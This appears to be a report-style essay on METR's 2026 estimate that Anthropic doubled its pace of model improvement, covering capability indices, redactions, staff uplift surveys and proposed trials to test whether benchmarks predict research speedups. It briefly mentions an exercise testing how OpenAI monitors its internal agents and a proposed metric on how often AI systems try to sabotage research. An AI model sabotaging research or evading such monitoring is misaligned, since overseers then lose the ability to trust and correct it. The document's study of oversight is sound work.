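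In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, AI 2027 forecasters Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure later revised to 75%. By August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%. Uplift lagged far behind most of the other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

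In November the largest error appeared to be in the opposite direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's new estimate of the pace at Anthropic to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace all human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, every forecaster in the group expected it in 2027. The new estimate of the speedup prompted this change, rather than a new benchmark score.

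## The outside assessment of acceleration at Anthropic in 2026

The forecasters moved their dates after METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR's staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a total effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, including some for unreleased models, as well as training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR also saw Anthropic's own analyses of AI speedup and its forecasts for a future model, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased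 models, so it depended heavily on figures that Anthropic supplied.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

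Readers can check only part of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The main evidence that remained public was a capability index.

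### How a capability index works

Because models saturate one benchmark after another, no single benchmark can track progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links many of them by assuming that each model has one level of capability and each benchmark one level of difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates models. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models that were tested on different benchmarks still get comparable capability values if other models were tested on both benchmarks.

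The index has arbitrary units, which Epoch AI fixes by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 134.3 (interval 129.9 to 138.7). Gemini 3 Pro, released 13 months later, scores about 20 points higher, at 154.0 (interval 151.5 to 158.4).

Saturation makes the newest models' index scores even less certain. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 140 and a = 0.1, a model at 140 on the index would score 50% and one at 170 would score 95%. An error of one percentage point in the benchmark score, perhaps from a few faulty questions, would change the estimated capability by 0.4 index points for the weaker model but by about 2 for the stronger one. Evaluators can avoid this problem if they keep adding harder benchmarks. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

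Anthropic's version, the AECI, applies the same idea to the company's own results, and METR used it to compare the two periods:

acceleration = index points per year since October 2025 / index points per year from March 2024 to October 2025

| METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement, from all the evidence | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |
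| Slope of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

### How firm the 1.9 is

The range is wide because only a few models determine each slope. Anthropic's trend line that spring used eight models and rose 13.6 points a year. At 1.9 times that rate, the index would gain about 26 points in a year. The true ratio, measured from the first model to the last, would be about 1.5 if the last model's score were five points too high and about 2.3 if it were five points too low.

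The conclusion depends as much on which models are included as on the shape of the line. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. In that case, later models would stay the same distance above the old trend, whereas lasting progress at 1.9 times the old rate would widen the gap by about one point a month. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's old line in April, and the next public Mythos models were about as far above it. In Mowshowitz's view, the internal models rule out the single jump.

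However, adding unreleased models can make progress appear to accelerate when it has not. Suppose an evaluator dates older models by their public release and newer ones by the day they were ready inside the company, three months before release. At 13.6 points a year, those three months add 3.4 points, so a year of unchanged progress would look 1.25 times as fast. The comparison is fair only if the evaluator dates models the same way in both periods. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, so Epoch AI repeated its trend analysis with scores filled in for every day between releases.

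METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores less reliable than Anthropic's. A third possibility is that other companies accelerated less than Anthropic.

Lewis's objection to measuring gaps between models applies more strongly to changes in speed. Lewis argues that rates of change are meaningful only on a scale with equal intervals, such as degrees Celsius. METR's ratio treats 26 index points near the top of the scale as twice as much progress as 13 points lower down. Under the formula above, each point is an equal step in the odds of success on a benchmark, but it may not be an equal step in what a model can do for a researcher. The objection doesn't rule out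 a real change in slope, but "twice as fast" describes progress on this index, and a different reasonable scale could give a different factor.

METR's finding is more striking because its baseline was already fast. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, almost exactly when METR's baseline period starts, so METR measured a second acceleration on top of an earlier one. The earlier one roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. It happened when AI was giving researchers little help, so a steeper slope is weak evidence of what caused an acceleration.

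### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

The obvious rival explanation was more computing power. Todd (2026) set out a sceptical case that spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, arguing that Mythos was one data point and that Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power to train it. Outsiders could not test this explanation because Anthropic does not publish how much computing power it uses for training.

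Steady growth in training computation raises an index steadily and adds equally to both slopes, so only faster growth could make the later slope steeper. METR, which had Anthropic's figures, is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. This is probably the firmest part of the attribution, since the company's records do not depend on anyone's impressions.

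Faster progress could still have causes other than AI assistance. A better training method could speed up progress, as seems to have happened in 2024. So could more researchers, more computing power for experiments rather than final training, or a shift of computing power from safety work to capabilities. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but the company dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

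METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. In Anthropic's April interviews, the people behind the gains also said AI had not helped them significantly. The 80% refers to the acceleration in October 2026, by which time Anthropic had been using much stronger models for months. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this part of the conclusion. METR calls the figure a guess with substantial uncertainty.

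If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI causes 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI, so AI multiplies its pace by 1.67. With the same 80% share, METR's low figure of 1.3 gives a factor of 1.2 from AI, and its high figure of 3 gives 2.1. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, but its low estimate is not.

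AI was producing this acceleration mostly by helping people. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

### Staff reports of a twelvefold uplift

In October, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift from internal models at about 12, three times the average they gave for Mythos Preview in April. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report, calls these figures informal. She finds them surprisingly consistent with a doubled pace, and reaches a similar number by another method.

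If better algorithms normally supply half to two-thirds of the progress in models, and growing computing power supplies the rest, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double while computing power grows as before. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to research, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore estimates that labour has to rise about 10 times, though she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

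The match between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the April survey's two corrections, for how staff read the question and for overestimated time savings, reduce 12 to between 4 and 5.4. The next table converts the uncorrected and corrected figures into a pace of capability progress, using Greenblatt's formula with two exponents for labour.

| Researcher uplift | Pace with Greenblatt's exponent, 0.55 | Pace with the exponent that Anthropic's April statement implied, about 0.25 |
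|---|---|---|
| 12, taken literally | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 4 to 5.4, after both corrections | 1.8 to 2.0 | 1.3 |

METR's central figures correspond to an acceleration from AI of about 1.7 times. That is roughly consistent with accurate staff reports and severe bottlenecks, but also with exaggerated reports and milder bottlenecks. The polls therefore can't confirm METR's estimate until someone establishes how strongly computing power limits research, and estimates of that still disagree widely.

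### What Anthropic had said in August

Anthropic published its own assessment on 14 August, almost three months before METR's, in a risk report covering February to July. The company rated the risk from automated research as low and judged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a technology blog, attributed this partly to models having saturated the company's best task-based tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that the company also had a stronger internal model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release.

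*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, read by METR, in which Anthropic was less sure than in the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

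METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in August on the same day as the assessment, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it disputes the judgement about the company's early-warning threshold, which METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed. In its response to the February report, by contrast, METR accepted the conclusion about risk but found the evidence for it inadequate.

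No method in use can settle that dispute. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, and METR's interval for the index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true factor could easily be on either side of the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing, as quoted by Cotra, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. All three statements are consistent with the same data. To use such a threshold, a company needs either a far more precise measure or a rule for acting while the answer is uncertain.

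### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

There seems to be no comparable public figure for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI's success rates for its agents and Google DeepMind's savings from AlphaEvolve show that AI is doing useful work, but not how fast either company's models are improving. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research carried out a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, but they were testing how the company monitors its internal agents.

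In April, Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* estimated an engineering speedup of about 1.6x at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the two companies were still about even in October, OpenAI might have accelerated about as much as Anthropic. But METR's lower result with all developers' models gives some reason to think Anthropic was ahead. Neither piece of evidence can replace OpenAI's own data.

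### How far to trust the assessment

Brinsa complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. METR largely concedes this, writing that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. The redacted evidence was not decisive even for those who saw it. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Globaia, in a summary of the findings, stresses that the result is a subjective estimate for one laboratory.

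METR was independent of Anthropic, but not completely. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a report for the Associated Press, note that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

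The direction of any bias is unclear. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating. The finding also suggested that the company had reached a safety threshold while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration. Most of those on the project still agreed with the conclusion, which makes them more credible than if the confidential data had confirmed what they already thought.

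Mowshowitz thinks the index is only the part of the case that METR was allowed to publish, and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, but redacted evidence can't persuade anyone who doubts METR's judgement. He suggests that Congress ask to see the full report. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk assessors'. If a second group examined the same confidential data and reached the same figure, readers wouldn't have to rely so much on METR alone.

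Readers disagree even more about what comes next. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the following 12 months, and considered still faster acceleration a significant risk. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it warned that it might be missing some. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends on the acceleration continuing, and one year of data with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot establish that it will.

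### Using scores to test scores

Tests of whether benchmarks predict real research acceleration have lacked a measured speedup to compare with rising benchmark scores. METR's assessment does not provide one, because the published speedup also consists of benchmark scores.

If Anthropic had started training its models on many more tasks resembling its benchmarks in late 2025, the models' scores would have climbed faster, the index would have risen more steeply, and METR would have measured an acceleration. A forecaster who had predicted acceleration from the high scores would have appeared to be right even if the company's research was moving at its old pace, because anything that inflates the scores inflates both the forecast and the measured outcome.

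The prediction, however, uses how high a model scores, while the outcome is how quickly its successors' scores rise. A laboratory could have models that score very well on research tasks while each new generation improved on the last by no more than before. A faster rise in scores after agents became capable is therefore some evidence that they helped. But it is one case at one company, in a year when nearly everything else about AI development was also changing.

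Other test results partly address this problem. METR ran its own tests on public models, so an error specific to Anthropic's index would not affect them. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons doubling every 3.6 months, about 1.9 times as fast as the long-run rate of 210 days but only about 1.2 times as fast as the 2025 rate of 135 days. The tasks had also changed since those earlier estimates. Like the benchmarks in Anthropic's index, METR's tasks are well specified and automatically checked, so they share the same weaknesses. METR considers the link between such tasks and broader capability uncertain.

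Evidence that does not consist of scores is harder to find, and most of it measures something other than the pace of research:

| Evidence | Why it avoids the circle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Comes from company records | Rules out one cause but does not measure progress |
| Interviews and staff polls | Come from people doing the research | People may have seen the scores, and misjudge their own speed |
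| Amount of code merged | Counts real output | Much of the extra code may be worth little |
| Share of research done by AI | Describes real work | AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up much |
| Revenue | Customers pay for work they find useful | Also depends on sales, prices and adoption |

Anthropic has begun to publish the share of its research that AI performs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring this share, how well people oversee agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Like the count of merged code, the share would show that agents are changing the work. Estimating a speedup from it still requires the assumptions about bottlenecks that have produced such different forecasts.

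Revenue is not a benchmark, but combined revenue can also give a false impression of acceleration. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined rate would have risen towards tenfold even if neither company had sped up.

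The estimates of algorithmic progress that METR saw may be the evidence that depends least on benchmarks. Researchers can measure such progress by how much less computing a new method needs to reach the same result, which can be a model's error in predicting ordinary text rather than its score on a task suite. If algorithms at Anthropic improved much faster by that measure after October 2025, while staff numbers and computing for experiments grew as before, the case for a research speedup would no longer depend on benchmarks. Anthropic redacted these estimates, so the public doesn't know how the company made them or whether they agree with the index.

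## Studies that could settle the question

Even if Anthropic published its estimates of algorithmic progress and they rose alongside benchmark scores, this would not show that the scores predict progress, because any two quantities that rise over time will correlate. Suppose a suite's scores rise by five points with each new model, while the number of meals served in the laboratory's canteen rises by 20%. Over eight models, the correlation between scores and meals would be 0.98.

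With eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to reach the usual 5% significance level, meaning that chance alone would produce such a strong link less than one time in 20. But that test treats each model as an independent observation, even though successive models follow the same trend. Researchers could correlate the changes from one model to the next, but that would leave seven observations and raise the threshold to about 0.75, and measurement errors could easily hide a real link.

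Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, had similar trouble with historical data on AI research. They estimated how much software efficiency improves when research effort doubles, partly by using the number of published papers to measure effort. Their central estimates were high enough for a runaway feedback loop, but the ranges included values that were too low. Allowing for limited computing power cut the estimates to a third, all below the level needed. Counts of papers on language models also miss ideas borrowed from other fields. Ho and Whitfill concluded that researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of such data.

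Cunningham and colleagues tried to convert points on the Epoch Capabilities Index into research productivity, also by comparing two dates. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of early 2025, when studies had not established any speedup. If staff had since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's reported in April 2026, the average gain would be:

gain per index point = 4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%

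In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%. The 9% figure counts everything that changed between the two dates, including better tools and new working habits, as an effect of better AI models. It also relies on a survey about a different AI model, Mythos Preview. With Greenblatt's April estimate of 1.55 instead of 4, the gain would be 2.8% per point. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask for a randomised trial that measures how much additional capability raises productivity.

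### Comparing models at the same time

If comparable people use different models in the same month, a general upward trend can't explain differences in their results. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 models or none. Tasks took about 8% less time for each year of model progress.

However, the quality of their work on analytical tasks averaged about 4.35 on a seven-point scale, whichever model they used. The models' own answers improved by about half a point with each tenfold increase in training computation, and the best models averaged more than 6. People improved the weaker models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse. A forecaster who had tested only the models would have wrongly expected a large rise in the quality of people's work.

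Merali's participants used chatbots with few tools, and their tasks took 26 minutes on average, so the result may not apply to researchers with agents. It also differs from the result of an earlier trial with 300 translators. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found that a tenfold increase in training computation made the translators 12.3% faster and improved their grades. A laboratory would have to measure the relationship on its own kind of work.

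Even a large trial contains few models. With 13 models, the correlation between a model's score and its average uplift would have to exceed 0.55 to be statistically significant. Adding participants makes the estimate of each model's uplift more precise, but testing reliably whether uplift rises with score requires more models.

### Four designs for a laboratory

The table outlines four possible studies. The costs are rough estimates that value a researcher's hour at $250.

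| | Staggered access | Fixed projects | Agents on finished tasks | Registered forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A research team | One attempt at a project | One task | One model release |
| Outcome | Planned milestones reached in six weeks | Best result within set time and computing budgets | Share of work that researchers accept | Error in the predicted speedup |
| Control | Teams with the previous model | The same projects with older models | The researcher's own solution | A forecast made without the scores |
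| Cost | Delayed benefits for half the teams | About $2 million | About $100,000 | A few days of work per release |
| Main bias | Teams share tools and computers | Chosen projects may suit AI | Researchers have already delegated the easiest tasks | Staff who know the forecast may influence the outcome |

In a staggered-access study, a laboratory with 40 research teams could give a new model to 20 randomly chosen teams and to the other 20 six weeks later. Each team would list its milestones before the random assignment. If the model raises output by 10%, the laboratory would lose 12 team-weeks of work because of the delay. A laboratory that already introduces models in stages would only have to randomise the order.

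Scores would pass this test if, over several releases, models with larger score gains brought larger speedups. Similar speedups after small and large score gains would be evidence that scores don't predict acceleration. But if a team's output over six weeks typically varies by 30% for unrelated reasons, the estimated effect of one release has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the laboratory could detect a 1.5x speedup but not a 1.1x speedup. It would need nearly 800 teams to distinguish a 9% gain from a 15% gain, the two figures in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation.

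Teams also affect each other. If a team with the new model builds a useful tool and shares it, the control teams speed up too, and the measured effect is too small. If that team's agents fill the computing cluster, the control teams slow down, and the measured effect is too large. Giving each team a fixed share of computing power would prevent this slowdown.

Models further apart on the index are easier to compare. Over ten index points, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by 2.4, and a 15% gain multiplies it by 4. A laboratory is unlikely to make whole teams use a year-old model for their real work, but it could have researchers use one for a set of fixed projects. For example, 24 researchers could each spend two weeks on each of three projects, using a different generation of model each time. With 12 projects in total, two researchers would attempt each project with each model.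 Each attempt would have $10,000 of computing power, and graders would not know which model the researcher had used.

METR's pilot compared two models on one task. Adding a third model could test a prediction. If the second model scores ten points above the first and makes researchers 1.3 times as fast, the simplest forecast for a third model scoring another ten points higher is a further factor of 1.3. A result close to that would support using scores to predict speedup, while a factor of 1 or 2 would count against it, provided the margin of error was small enough. Some of the projects should have no automatic check, because otherwise the study would repeat the bias of the task suites.

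The same study could test how far computing power limits the gains. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues would vary the amount of labour too, but they note that this would be expensive and suggest replacing some human labour with AI labour. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, though this would again rely on people's impressions. Experiments also can't easily show whether small-scale findings hold for the largest models, since testing this takes a full-scale training run.

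A laboratory could test whether benchmark scores predict usable work, an earlier step than acceleration, by running agents on tasks its researchers have already finished. When a researcher completes a task, the laboratory would restore the code and data to their state before the task and have several agents attempt it without human help. The researcher would then judge each result without knowing which model produced it. Judging four models on 200 tasks, at half an hour per result, would take 400 hours. Chan and colleagues point out that adding an AI-only test takes few extra resources when a human result already exists.

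If researchers accept about half of a model's results, 200 tasks give a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Benchmark scores would pass the test if they ranked the models in the same order as the researchers did, and if the pattern from three models predicted the fourth's acceptance rate. A high-scoring model whose work researchers mostly rejected would be evidence against them. The laboratory should include tasks that researchers had delegated as well as those they kept. Otherwise, the remaining tasks would get harder with each release and hide the models' improvement. The laboratory would also have to prevent agents from finding the finished solution.

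Registered forecasts guard against choosing the evidence after seeing the results. If a laboratory tries 20 benchmark suites that are unrelated to speedup, and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass a 5% significance test. A forecaster would therefore name the suite, the formula and the expected speedup before staff receive the model. An outsider would keep the forecast sealed until staggered access or another trial had measured the outcome.

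Researchers should compare the score-based forecast with one that continues the trend in past speedups. If scores add no information, the score-based forecast should still be closer about half the time. Its chance of being closer for all of the first five releases would then be 1 in 32, and anything short of that record could plausibly be luck. If it did no better than the trend forecast over many releases, scores would be useless for predicting speedups, even if both forecasts were fairly accurate.

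### Staff who won't work without AI

In all four designs, the researchers can keep using AI, which avoids the refusals that biased METR's late-2025 trial. But researchers used to the newest model may also resent having to use a much older one. If some abandon projects after being assigned the old model, evaluators should count the best result those researchers reached before stopping, because leaving those attempts out would make the old model look better than it was.

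Measuring the total benefit of AI requires some people to work without it. METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay to persuade more people to agree to this. It has also considered assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the study would need more people to detect the same effect. A laboratory could order its employees to comply, but it would lose some of their output.

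### What laboratories already record

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research. Four concern only human oversight of AI, including one on how often AI systems try to sabotage research. The others include AI's scores on research tasks, trials comparing people and AI, staff surveys, AI's part in major decisions, and lists of what AI may do without approval. Cunningham and colleagues have a shorter list of priorities. They want to know how fast algorithms are improving, how research spending is split among staff, data, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

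| Measurement | What a laboratory holds | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on research tasks | Results for its own models | Repeat the tests on public models |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed result | Much of the data, though it may need extra training runs | Rough estimates from public models |
| Number of researchers | Personnel records | Estimates from online profiles |
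| Computing power used for training, experiments and internal agents | Usage records, which it may have to sort | Rough estimates from spending |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | Accounts | Partial estimates from public filings |
| Researchers' time by activity | Little without new tracking software | Nothing without access |
| Defects in AI's work | Scattered records that need labelling | Little without access |

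A laboratory could therefore supply much of this without a new study, and Anthropic has already shown some of it to METR. The missing measurements include records of when people found defects, which would show how many failures get past review. The rule for delegation depends on that number. Time records are also missing, and they would show how much of the job agents speed up.

The share of research spending that goes to running agents could even give a rough estimate of what an index point is worth. A laboratory that spends its money well will keep buying each input until another dollar on any of them adds the same amount of research. An input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues combine this with γ, which measures how much a more capable agent is worth compared with more copies of the old one:

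gain in research effort per index point ≈ γ × agents' share of research spending

Older estimates of γ range from 0.15 to 0.3. If agents account for 10% of research spending, each index point adds 1.5% to 3%. Even with a γ of 0.3, agents would have to account for half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold. This method assumes that laboratories already know how useful agents are, so it can't replace a trial. Cunningham and colleagues also found no data on the share of spending.

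These measurements may also give little warning. Chan and colleagues note that many of them record automation only after it has happened. If people were still needed for just one essential step, automating that step might barely change the measurements but greatly speed up progress.

### Confidentiality and disclosure rules

Chan and colleagues consider a company's division of computing power highly sensitive because it reveals the company's resources and research productivity to competitors. They suggest that governments collect these figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect individual companies but could not show whether the laboratory with the highest benchmark scores had also sped up its research the most.

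A test of predictive validity requires publishing the forecast speedup, the measured speedup and the uncertainty in each, but not what the researchers discovered. Anthropic let METR publish an overall estimate of its pace but redacted most of the best evidence to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A laboratory and an outside evaluator could agree before a study on which results to publish, so that the laboratory could not withhold an unwelcome one.

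Outsiders would also need to check the underlying records, because a company might understate automation to avoid government intervention. METR had some access of this kind at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could also hire outside organisations to collect data, for example by giving researchers a standard survey.

The law requires little of this. According to Chan and colleagues, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53) requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A company could do that without measuring how much its models speed up research. The EU AI Act requires some disclosure of computing power for the systems it covers. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the way California applies its law to affect AI governance elsewhere.

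The United States has no single federal law aimed at companies developing highly capable AI, and no broad duty to disclose alarming new capabilities (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). To test whether benchmarks predict research acceleration, a rule would also have to make companies report each model's benchmark scores and the research speedup measured from using it.
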